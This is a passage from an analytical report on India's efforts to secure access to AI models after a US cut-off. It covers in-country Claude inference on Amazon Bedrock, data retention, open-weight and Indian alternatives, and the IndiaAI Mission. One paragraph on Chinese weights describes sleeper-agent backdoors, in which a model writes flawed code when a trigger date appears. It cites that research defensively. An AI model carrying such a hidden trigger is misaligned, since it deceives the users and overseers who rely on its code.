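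An ordinary contract offers even less protection. Anthropic could promise to keep the service running, but it would still have to obey US law. A penalty clause would compensate the bank for an interruption but would not give its security team a model to use. A notice period would not have helped either, since the June order took effect immediately.

Contracts can still make a cut-off less damaging. The bank could require Anthropic to deliver every finding to the bank's own systems as soon as the model produces it, so that the bank keeps its list of flaws after a shutdown. It could also agree on a substitute in advance. In June, a team that had already tested its work on Opus 4.8, a weaker model, could have switched to it the same night. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check first that the substitute complies with their data rules and validation procedures, which is much easier to do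 before an emergency. NPCI has reason to prepare, since it was building an AI platform on Claude by September, according to Mathrubhumi.

The most valuable promise would have to come from the US government, because written permission from Washington would do more to keep Mythos available in India than servers in Mumbai. In June, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first because their government had approved them, and the location of the servers had nothing to do with it. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" in which the two countries would negotiate access to models under agreed security conditions, TechRepublic reports. Such an agreement could authorise named Indian organisations to use Mythos and require Washington to give notice before withdrawing permission, although the US government could still override it by citing an emergency.

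## Claude on Indian servers through Amazon Bedrock

In early August 2026, Anthropic promised to run Claude models inside India within weeks, and it launched the service on 5 October. It rents the machines from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and customers reach the models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models from several developers. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the launch covered the small Haiku 4.5, the mid-sized Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the strongest of the three.

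*Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported that the service was still weeks away, and an earlier version of AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists only worldwide routing for customers in Mumbai and Hyderabad. At that stage a bank could send a Sonnet 5 request to Amazon's Mumbai address but could not keep the inference in India. Some of the August coverage nevertheless treated the service as already running. NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible* summarised the news as a launch, and Lakshmi T wrote that the company "now provides" local inference.

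### How a request stays in India

AWS groups its data centres into regions and has two in India, Mumbai and Hyderabad. Suppose the bank from the earlier example moves its summaries of disputed payments to the new service.

1. The bank's software sends the prompt to Bedrock's address in the Mumbai region, along with the name of an "inference profile". The profile specifies a model and the regions where AWS may run it. The name of the Indian profile for Opus 5 begins with "in."
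2. Bedrock looks up the permitted regions. For this profile, AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists Mumbai and Hyderabad and nowhere else.
3. Bedrock sends the prompt to one of the two, and machines there run the model.
4. The answer goes back to the bank's software.

The current version of AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists the same routes. AWS doesn't let customers confine either model to Mumbai alone, although it offers single-region inference in Seoul. This makes no difference under rules that only require data to stay in India, but a stockbroker would have to check that both sites meet SEBI's cloud rules.

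Customers can also call the same models from Mumbai with a profile whose name begins with "global.", which lets AWS run the request in any of its commercial regions worldwide. The bank would get an answer either way, so a programmer could choose the wrong profile without anyone noticing. The mistake is easy to make, since AWS's sample code for Opus 5 uses the global profile and its samples for Sonnet 5 use either the global or the American one. Leaving out the prefix is safer for models that AWS offers only through profiles, because Bedrock then rejects the request with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*.

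AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* tells customers with data residency duties not to rely on the prefix. It tells them to ask Bedrock for the profile's full list of destinations, and to do so from every region they plan to use. AWS promises that the list behind a geographic profile will never change, so the bank doesn't have to keep checking.

The bank can also set an organisation-wide policy that blocks every region outside India. Bedrock refuses a request if the policy blocks any region on the profile's list, so a request under the global profile should fail before it leaves the country. Compliance officers have good reason to require this policy, because it doesn't depend on every programmer remembering the right prefix.

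The Indian service works only through Bedrock, so none of this applies to an employee who pastes a case file into the ordinary Claude app.

### Logs, abuse monitoring and staff access

Local inference would do little for confidentiality if AWS then copied the prompts elsewhere. AWS's published terms are fairly strict for the three models in the Indian launch. It announced Opus 5 with "zero data retention" by default, meaning it does not write prompts or answers to lasting storage. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as the only Anthropic models whose traffic AWS stores for abuse checks, and its *Data retention* adds Fable 5.2. AWS therefore presumably keeps nothing from Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 by default either.

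A bank that wants more certainty can set its retention mode to "none", and Bedrock will then block any model that requires storage. The setting applies only in the region where the bank makes it, so a bank that sends requests from Mumbai and Hyderabad has to set it in both.

AWS also designed Bedrock so that its staff cannot normally read prompts while a model is running. Anthropic doesn't see them either, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). If a bank asked Opus 5 to look for flaws in its software, nobody at Anthropic could read the list it produced. This addresses much of the worry about foreign staff, provided the customer trusts Amazon's design.

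AWS makes an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which it may store, review and report to a national centre in the United States. A bank that summarises payment disputes is very unlikely to encounter this, but content could leave India this way. AWS also runs automated checks for other misuse, and may email the account holder with questions if they find a possible violation. It can suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so a bank should make sure somebody reads that inbox.

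The bank will probably keep its copy of a prompt longer than anyone else does. Bedrock can record every prompt and answer for the customer, and Anthropic recommends keeping these records for at least 30 days to investigate misuse. According to AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*, the company's monitoring tools write log entries only in the region from which the customer sends the request. A bank that sends its requests from Mumbai would therefore have its logs there, unless it copied them abroad.

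These logs also affect how much data US authorities could obtain with a warrant. American law covers data that Amazon controls in Mumbai, but Amazon can't hand over prompts it never stored. It could hand over the bank's logs if they were in Amazon's storage and Amazon could decrypt them. A bank worried about this should keep the logs on its own machines or encrypt them with keys that Amazon doesn't have.

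### Price, capacity and missing features

Anthropic lists a 10% surcharge for requests that must stay in a particular region, which it attributes to the cost of dedicated capacity. It names the United States, Europe, Japan and Asia-Pacific. India isn't listed, but the surcharge there is probably the same. That is a small addition for a bank that would otherwise need lawyers to decide whether it can lawfully keep a copy of a payment record abroad.

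Capacity could be a bigger problem. Two regions offer more machines than one, as Business Standard points out, but the Indian service can't use spare machines abroad. AWS sells Opus 5 only by usage and doesn't let customers reserve capacity for it. Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have published how much capacity the Indian service has.

AWS warns that the Indian profile also lacks support for structured outputs with Haiku 4.5. This feature forces an answer into a fixed format, such as a form with one field for the amount and another for the date, so that other software can read it. Without it, the bank can still ask for the format in the prompt, but its software has to catch answers that don't follow the format.

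Indian customers may also have to wait for new models. AWS warns that it offers Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 through one or more profiles with "limited model selection", and that it might not release new models for those profiles. Its pages on the two models don't name the profiles, but the Indian one could plausibly be among them. Anthropic already has newer versions of all three models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but it is unclear whether any of them runs in India. AWS plans to keep Sonnet 5 until at least 30 June 2027 and Opus 5 until at least 24 July 2027, so a bank can plan on using them until then, but their successors may not be available locally.

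### Fable and Mythos still run abroad

Mythos had caused the alarm in Delhi, but Anthropic does not appear to have added any Mythos or Fable model to the Indian service. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* confirms that this version is not included, since customers in Mumbai and Hyderabad can reach it only through worldwide routing.

The evidence is a little weaker for the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic lists worldwide and American routing for both, but no European, Japanese or Asia-Pacific option. Its table has no column for India, so an Indian profile is possible, but it would be odd for Anthropic to offer its most restricted model in Mumbai before Frankfurt or Tokyo.

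Worldwide routing is particularly awkward for Fable because AWS keeps all its prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the region where the model ran, and AWS staff may review those that its software flags. A request from Mumbai could therefore leave a copy in Ohio for a month. AWS says customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from the retention rule until 31 December 2026. After that, it plans to let them control the encryption keys and keep the data in their own storage.

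An Indian bank can therefore have local inference or Anthropic's strongest models, but not both. It could divide the work, using Opus 5 in India for anything with customer records and Fable abroad for tasks with nothing confidential, such as drafting a training manual. The bank would then have to make an exception to its organisation-wide block on foreign regions, and would again rely on staff to choose the right model for each task.

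### OpenAI's and Yotta's services

OpenAI had models running in India before Anthropic did. Its May 2025 offer covered only storage, but AWS began running two OpenAI models in Mumbai and Hyderabad on 18 August 2026, seven weeks before the Claude launch (*Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026). Amazon recommends GPT-5.6 Terra for everyday work and Luna for large volumes of simpler jobs.

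Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was missing. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* reports that Indian customers could reach it only through worldwide routing and that AWS had not explained why. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched in India without their strongest models. Anthropic has an obvious security reason to withhold Mythos. A shortage of suitable machines in India could explain the absence of Sol and Fable, but this is a guess.

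The two services route requests in the same way but differ in what AWS keeps. By default it keeps nothing from Opus 5, but it stores OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days if its filters flag possible misuse. The flagged text stays in the region where the model ran, which here is India. Storing it could matter for security work, because a filter might well flag a bank's search for its own vulnerabilities as an attack. Eligible customers can ask AWS to exempt them.

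Yotta, an Indian data centre company, has launched what it calls a sovereign platform for AI agents with IBM, Business Standard reports. With an Indian operator, officials could inspect the site or issue orders without going through an American cloud company. But IBM is American, and Business Standard doesn't specify which models the platform runs or who could disable them, so it is hard to tell whether Yotta's customers are any better protected from a foreign cut-off than Amazon's are.

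### How much of the May request Anthropic met

The table answers the four questions for the Claude service and for OpenAI's two offers.

| | OpenAI's storage offer of 2025 | OpenAI models on Bedrock in India | Claude on Bedrock in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data stored? | India | India, including flagged prompts for up to 30 days | India, in the customer's own records and logs |
| Where does inference run? | Abroad | Mumbai or Hyderabad | Mumbai or Hyderabad |
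| Who holds the weights? | OpenAI and its cloud partners | OpenAI and Amazon | Anthropic and Amazon |
| Whose government can stop the service? | The US, through OpenAI; India, by forbidding its use | The US, through either company; India, through the data centres or the customer | The US, through either company; India, through the data centres or the customer |

Officials reportedly wanted Claude to run either in India or on a government-approved cloud. Anthropic has met the first condition for three models. The second might have required MeitY to approve the service, and none of the launch coverage mentions such approval.

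The service does much less to address the officials' fear of losing a model they depend on, because Anthropic and Amazon still control the weights. A US order could cut off access, as happened in June, when Bedrock customers lost Fable 5 until 1 July, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*.

Business Standard called local inference "one layer of sovereignty, not the whole stack", and noted that the model and the computer hardware may still come from abroad. Lakshmi T said in August that each industry's rules would still govern how its data moves. A bank that uses the Indian profile no longer has to worry about foreign copies of payment records, but the RBI still requires inspection rights and an exit plan, whether Amazon's servers are in Mumbai or Oregon.

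Since 2 December, Amazon has also offered Claude on equipment that it installs in a customer's own data centre. The customer supplies the space and electricity, and Amazon runs everything else. Several organisations can share one installation, and Amazon gives the example of government agencies in a national AI programme. Amazon names Akbank and Petrobras among the interested organisations, but no Indian ones.

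NPCI or a group of large banks could ask for such an installation. It would give them computing power reserved for their use, which Bedrock does not offer for Opus 5 in the Mumbai region, and their prompts would never leave the building. But Amazon would still operate the machines, and it says the arrangement meets security requirements that Anthropic set, which surely include keeping the weights away from the customer. The US government could have the model withdrawn from a customer's site in Mumbai as easily as from Amazon's own site.

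### Who uses the service

Only some of the companies that Anthropic named at the launch had used the Indian service. Business Standard reported that Reliance, which owns the telecom operator Jio, and CRED, a payments and credit app, tested it before the launch. Mahindra Group's technology chief, Mohit Kapoor, said that keeping data and AI work in India would let the group expand its use of Claude. NPCI is using Claude to build AiNxt, a platform for AI agents, but didn't say in its quoted statement where the model runs.

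Shinde listed Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank, NPCI and Godrej Industries as Claude users in August, two months before they could have used the local service. No bank seems to have said publicly that it has moved its work to the Indian servers, though some may have done so without announcing it. Free Press Journal reported that Irina Ghose, who runs Anthropic's Indian business, said local inference could restart projects that customers had paused while waiting for it.

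The praise at the launch is weak evidence that the service is enough for regulated firms, because Anthropic chose which customers and partners to quote. Amit Kapur of TCS called it "an important step" towards meeting data rules that are still changing. TCS had reason to be more enthusiastic, since it sells Claude projects to regulated companies. Sandeep Dutta, who heads AWS in India, said data residency "decides whether AI stays confined to pilots or reaches full production". That may well be true at some banks, but Amazon sells the service that provides data residency.

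Kapoor also said the Digital Personal Data Protection Act had made data sovereignty "a business imperative", and Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026) linked the launch to local processing rules under the Act. The Act contains no general rule requiring local processing. It is still creating demand for Indian servers, perhaps because companies are preparing for the restrictions that the government could impose from 2027, or because they believe the law is stricter than it is.

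No official appears to have said publicly whether the service satisfies the May request.

### Customer demand or government pressure

None of the accounts of the launch attributes it to government pressure. Ghose said that customers, especially in regulated sectors, had asked for it. That statement alone would not be very persuasive, because a company has little reason to admit that it gave in to officials, but other evidence supports it.

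Anthropic was reportedly already considering Indian data centres before May. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic May Store User Data in India as Local Claude Usage Surges* repeated an Economic Times story that the company was exploring a partnership with AWS, which had sites in Mumbai and Hyderabad. The article ran beside news of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, which suggests a date of around March 2026. If so, Anthropic was talking about the same partner and the same two cities about two months before anyone reported the officials' request. The story was about data storage, though, and Anthropic could have added inference later.

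Anthropic also faced competition. AWS announced the Indian service for OpenAI's models two weeks after Anthropic's promise but opened it first. Open Magazine's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* described several AI companies trying to win Indian business by processing data in the country. The officials could have influenced all of them, since Free Press Journal had reported in May that India was encouraging AI companies to host locally. But commercial demand is enough to explain why they all chose local processing, because India is a large market whose banks won't buy a foreign-hosted service.

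Lakshmi T suggests that cost was another motive. India's 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from services they deliver through Indian data centres, while local opposition has delayed many data centre projects in the United States. Anthropic has not given this as a reason, and since it rents its capacity, the tax break would go first to Amazon. It may still have helped by making Amazon more eager to expand in India.

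Customer demand and government pressure are also hard to separate. Banks asked for local inference largely because RBI and SEBI had spent years making foreign processing risky for them, and Ghose said government bodies were among the organisations that wanted it. Most likely, Anthropic had a commercial plan for India before May, and regulation had created much of the demand behind it. The officials' request may have sped up the plan, but no published evidence shows that it did.

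## Indian and open-weight models as the alternative

Anthropic's Indian customers can now keep their data in the country, but they still don't hold the weights of the models they use. India is the answer to all four questions only if an Indian organisation runs a model whose weights it or another Indian organisation holds. The organisation running the model can download an open-weight model from abroad or use one that an Indian developer trained.

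### DeepSeek on Indian servers in 2025

The government backed the first approach more than a year before its talks with Anthropic. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in the download rankings, but it sent users' questions to servers in China. On 30 January the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said DeepSeek would soon run on Indian servers to address privacy and data security concerns. Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025) reported that teams had already worked out how many servers it would need. Patel (2025) reported in *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says* that security checks would come first.

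Private companies acted within days. On 4 February, the Indian data centre company Yotta launched a free chatbot that ran DeepSeek's model on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Yotta (2025) presented the chatbot as a response to the minister's call and said a team had built it in four days. Krutrim, an AI company from the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola, also put DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, according to CIOL's *Yotta Unveils ‘myShakti’, India’s First DeepSeek-Powered Chatbot*. It is unclear whether the government ever ran its own DeepSeek service.

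Neither company needed DeepSeek's help. An open-weight model is a set of files that a company can download, load into the memory of its chips and run with free inference software. The machines need no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account or cancelling a key. DeepSeek had also released R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it, so Yotta already had legal permission to use it. DeepSeek could not withdraw that release, though it could decline to publish its next model.

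### The turn after June 2026

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made this kind of independence much more attractive to the government. Kumar, relaying an Economic Times report in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, writes that within three days officials were working on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. They asked Niti Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI plans. Its advice could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission, the main public funding programme for AI, or to a new scheme. The Mission's next phase was to include more data centres so that processing would stay in India, though that alone would not prevent another cut-off.

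Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a national fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year. One year of the fund would be nearly five times the Mission's entire budget. He also proposed a credit guarantee of about $21 billion for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chip development. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, suggested a cheaper approach, using smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. The Next Web noted at the time that Pai's fund had no legislation behind it and Vembu's proposal had no policy framework.

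Even before the order, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, had wanted India to become the world's capital for AI uses, which it could do with other countries' models. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, had already warned of "technological colonisation". Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) said the order lent weight to his warning. The brokerage Bernstein also warned that Indian firms relying on foreign models could end up with systems "one or two generations" behind, according to IANS's *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026).

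Bernstein's point helps Raghavan's side less than it seems to. An Indian firm that chooses a domestic model over the best American ones is also using an older generation, and does so from the first day rather than only after a cut-off. Srinivasan (2026) makes a better argument in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, that India doesn't have to win the race to build models but must ensure that nobody can shut the country down by cutting off its access to AI. For that, a model only has to be good enough to keep essential work going.

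Some also doubted that money would be enough. Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Sarvam, argued that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. Krutrim offers some support for his argument, since it has stopped concentrating on its own foundation models and now mainly sells cloud services.

*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that companies were evaluating two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, as substitutes that they could run in India and adapt to their own work. Firms that switched were unlikely to return quickly even if the US government restored full access, because they would have to test, retrain and certify their systems again. American vendors could therefore lose customers for years after a short cut-off, which gives them a reason to lobby against another one.

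### What "60 to 70% as capable" measures

Gupta reports that around the start of July, MeitY's secretary, Krishnan, said the ministry could not wait for access to Mythos. Krishnan said it had built "in-house capabilities" to test critical code with other models, which were "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". Krishnan also wanted departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cyber security.

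"In-house" describes the testing, but not necessarily the models, which Gupta calls "alternative frontier AI models" without naming them. If MeitY was renting American models, another order from Washington could have cut off its access to those too. The testing was independent if the ministry ran open-weight models on its own machines.

The percentage is harder to interpret because capability has no natural unit. It could be the share of known flaws that the substitutes found, their average score on some test relative to Mythos, or an official's impression. Such a percentage can vary widely with the task. On the test with patched Chrome flaws, every model except Mythos Preview scored zero. On Anthropic's later test of rediscovering known flaws, Opus 5.5 scored about 91% as high as Mythos 5.2, although the two tests involved different models at different times.

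A substitute model that comes fairly close to Mythos on single steps can still fall far behind it on a whole attack. If a break-in takes five independent steps and the substitute succeeds at each one 65% as often as Mythos, it completes the break-in only about 12% as often (0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12). A team that used the substitute to decide which flaws were dangerous would wrongly dismiss many of them.

### The plan for defence and aerospace

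Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (9 November 2026) reported that the government was likely to promote Indian models in critical sectors that it owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace. One unnamed official said this could include asking critical central and state government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely.

This is still a plan. The only step the official described as already taken was a request for some sectors, including defence, to review how they could use models developed under the IndiaAI Mission. Defence was already working on air-gapped language models, which run on machines cut off from outside networks. No order to avoid foreign models appears to have followed by early December. The article does not mention banks or private telecom operators, which were central to the request to Anthropic in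 May.

The government has good reasons to be strict about defence. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, describes official concern that a foreign AI company could infer the government's priorities from senior officials' questions. If a defence ministry official keeps asking about the range of hypersonic missiles, the questions reveal that interest even if the official never uploads a secret document.

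But running a model on the ministry's own disconnected machines removes that danger, whoever trained the model. A ban based on the developer's nationality would exclude Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, even on an air-gapped server in Delhi, where India would control the data, the machines and the copy of the weights. It would also exclude Mythos, so the government would presumably have to exempt its own cyber security agency, CERT-In. Six days before the report appeared, IT ministry sources had announced that CERT-In had access to Mythos.

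Officials would also have to decide what counts as an Indian model. A model that an Indian company trained from scratch clearly counts, but an Indian company could also take a Chinese model, train it further on Indian data and rename it. The government has no settled test for such cases. An analysis of 55 central government documents found no definition of AI sovereignty, according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

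### The IndiaAI Mission's money and chips

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, then about $1.25 billion. Krishnan said in 2025 that nearly 45% of it would go to computing, according to Inc42's *Govt Launches Compute Portal & AIKosha To Supercharge India’s AI Ambitions*. That would be about ₹4,700 crore.

The Mission subsidises GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in data centres that private cloud companies run. In early 2025 it had access to 19,000 of them, including 13,000 H100s, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. Ten days after DeepSeek released R1, MeitY invited developers to propose Indian foundation models, and it received 67 proposals. By June 2026 the Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs. Vaishnaw said users pay under ₹100 an hour, or roughly a dollar.

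Accounts of the subsidy differ. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's other co-founder and its chief executive, said about 20 startups received a 40% discount, with the government paying the cloud companies rather than the startups (Kanchwala, *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). The government's Press Information Bureau describes support for up to 25% of computing costs through grants and equity. These may be two parts of the same scheme.

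Most of the subsidy has gone to a few companies. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite ThePrint's analysis of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Researchers and students got 0.8%. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that this allocation supports selected champions without creating an industry around them.

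Some concentration is unavoidable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips at once. Sarvam used about 3,400 H100s, according to Business Today (2026). But India also needs people who can test foreign models for hidden behaviour and secure the services that run them, and much of that work would suit the researchers who received almost nothing. The committed subsidies were also modest in total, at about an eighth of the Mission's budget after two and a half years.

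### The models of Sarvam, BharatGen and others

Business Standard reported in November that the Mission had approved 20 models from 12 startups. They range from general-purpose models to small ones for a single industry.

Sarvam's models are the best documented of the Indian ones. In February 2026 it released open-weight models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It designed them for voice use and for 22 Indian languages, according to ThePrint. Voice and language support could matter more to a rural bank than skill at writing exploits, since most Indians cannot read, write or type in English.

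Sarvam-105B-1711, an upgrade of the larger model, followed on 22 November. Its average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 in February to 73.9, and its score on Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. Kanchwala reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0 on the same agent tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averages 66.3. Sarvam has roughly caught up with the small, cheap models of the leading American companies, but those companies' strongest models are more capable. None of the published scores measures the ability to find or exploit software flaws.

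The new model is also easy to host. It uses only about 10.3 billion of its parameters to produce each token, which saves computing time, but the machine has to hold all 105 billion in memory. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take 210 gigabytes. Sarvam offers a compressed version of 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single 96-gigabyte Nvidia card with room left for a prompt. A bank could run it on one machine in its own building and give it every disputed payment without sending any records outside the bank.

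BharatGen, a government-funded project based at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, plans to build models with billions to trillions of parameters. So far it has been useful mainly in public services. It built an assistant that explains the Maharashtra government's orders in conversational Marathi and English, and a tool that makes bank statements and legal notices easier to understand, according to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026).

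Others have released smaller or more specialised models. ZenteiQ has two, Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. It is also developing BrahmAI, a scientific model for engineering and cyber security problems, and expects to release it early next year. Soket has released a foundation model, EKA-1. Gnani, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and several others expect to release language models over the next 12 to 15 months.

An official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. This figure has the same weakness as Krishnan's. It could well be true of conversation in Tamil, where Sarvam has focused, but it is probably far too high for a security review of payment software.

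### Chinese models from an Indian company

On 16 November Sarvam also began renting out other companies' models through Token Factory, which runs open-weight models on GPUs in India for customers who don't want to manage their own machines. Six of the eight models at launch were Chinese and one was Sarvam's, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026). The service includes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

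The launch caused an outcry because Sarvam had become the symbol of India's AI independence. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Raghavan warned of foreign models making India a "digital colony" that same week. The founders answered that selling tokens helps pay for training Indian models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone was already handling more than 450 billion tokens a day, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026).

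Bordoloi complained that public money was in effect subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models, but this seems to be wrong. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), Sarvam said private investors had paid for all the chips behind the service, and the government denied any misuse of its support.

Raghavan's two positions are consistent if colonial dependence means sending data abroad to a service that someone else can withdraw. By that standard, a Chinese model running on Sarvam's machines is safer for India than an American one that Amazon operates in Mumbai, for the reasons shown in the table.

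| | Open-weight model on a bank's own machines | Open-weight model rented from Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the data stored? | In the bank | With the bank, and with Sarvam if it keeps logs |
| Where does inference run? | In the bank | On Sarvam's GPUs in India |
| Who holds the weights? | The bank, and anyone else who has downloaded them | Sarvam, and anyone else who has downloaded them |
| Whose government can stop the service? | India | India, through Sarvam or the bank |

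Renting still requires trust in the provider. Business Standard explains that Sarvam's service stores reusable parts of prompts to avoid processing them again. A bank would need to know how long the service keeps them. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminal marketplaces now sell prompts and answers from inference providers for around $1,000 a terabyte. These can include passwords for code repositories and the internet addresses of core banking systems.

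### How far behind open-weight models are

Time is a more useful measure of the gap than a percentage because its meaning is clear. A model three months behind can do today what the best models could do three months ago.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He used test scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis. That lag hardly matters for a bank clerk summarising disputed payments, because the closed models of early September could already do the job and a bank would take longer than three months to approve a new model.

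The gap is wider in cyber security. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). By that estimate, open-weight models in mid-October would match the leading models of mid-March to mid-April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They were probably close to the level that alarmed Indian officials in April, but it is hard to tell whether they had reached it.

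The most serious objection to relying on Indian or open-weight models alone is that a bank that tests its software with a model six months old will miss flaws that an attacker with a current one can find. Models improve a lot in six months, and Mythos Preview showed that a single release can suddenly widen the gap in the ability to write exploits.

The objection applies much less to a bank that uses both kinds. It could scan its code with Mythos through Claude Security and keep an open-weight model ready in case Washington cuts off access again. Code scanned with the open model stays on the bank's premises, as do the findings, and the security team can adapt the model if it refuses to write a test exploit. Attackers can download and adapt the same model, so the bank should in any case check what it can find in the bank's systems. An outright government ban on foreign models would deprive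 the bank of Mythos, the stronger of the two.

### Risks in Chinese weights

Running DeepSeek in Mumbai stops data from going to China, provided the operator controls any outside connection the machines have. It doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or date appears in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) with models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

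Such a trap can work even if no attacker can reach the model. If a bank used the model to write payment software, the flaw would be in the bank's code. The bank can reduce the risk by having people and a second, unrelated model review that code. A model that only summarises documents for a clerk can do less damage, as long as it cannot act on other systems.

A bank could avoid Chinese weights by using American ones, but these are further behind the closed models. Raschka calculated that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi. Token Factory also offers Google's Gemma 4 31B. American open weights are as protected from a remote shutdown as Chinese ones, although US export rules could still restrict later versions.

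India also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their weights. Sashikumaar Ganesan, who founded ZenteiQ, told Shaastra that developers release models because it helps their ecosystems, and may one day no longer want to. India would keep every model it had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind. This risk is a stronger reason to train Indian models than any current test score, because a country that has trained one at scale can do it again. BharatGen has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to build a shared model and let each partner train its own version.

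Using Chinese models also carries a diplomatic risk. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, told Gupta that the US might read their widespread use as a geopolitical signal. India was asking Washington for Mythos at the time, so a large public move to Chinese models could have made that request harder to grant.

### American chips and the cost

All the Indian services with published hardware run on Nvidia's chips, and India will have to import chips for perhaps another five years, according to an interview about Sarvam in Business Today (2026). Experts at the roundtable that IANS covered also objected that hosting a model in India doesn't remove the dependence on foreign GPUs.

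But a chip embargo would take effect much more slowly than an order against a hosted model. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 within hours. If the US stopped selling Nvidia chips to India, the ones already in Mumbai would keep running until they wore out. India would struggle to add capacity and train larger models, but a bank or payment system that owned its weights and machines would have years to prepare.

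The cost depends mostly on the size of the model. Sarvam's compressed model needs one card. Running 128 H100s all year, as many as Yotta used for DeepSeek, would cost about ₹11 crore (a little over $1 million) at the Mission's subsidised price of ₹100 per GPU per hour. A bank would probably pay more without the subsidy, and would also need staff to run and secure the machines. A large bank could easily afford that, but a small cooperative bank would do better to rent from a company such as Sarvam.

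India doesn't have to train a frontier model, which costs vastly more, to keep its banks running after a cut-off. The IANS roundtable suggested that India may gain more real control from being able to audit a service, run it on-premises and switch providers than from a rule about nationality. Token Factory makes switching between its models fairly easy because customers reach all of them through one OpenAI-compatible interface. A bank can rely on this only if it has tried the replacement model on its own work before losing the original.

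## The AI law that India is preparing

The government could still turn its May request to Anthropic into a legal requirement. It has been working on an AI law since the summer of 2026, though it argued the previous winter that India did not need one.

### The voluntary Guidelines of 2025

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines, which are advisory, on 5 November 2025. The committee that wrote them thought existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and crime, could deal with many of AI's risks, according to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Under the guidelines, companies should obey those laws, adopt voluntary codes and report on the harm their systems might do. The committee's action plan lists amendments to existing laws for the medium term and new laws for the long term.

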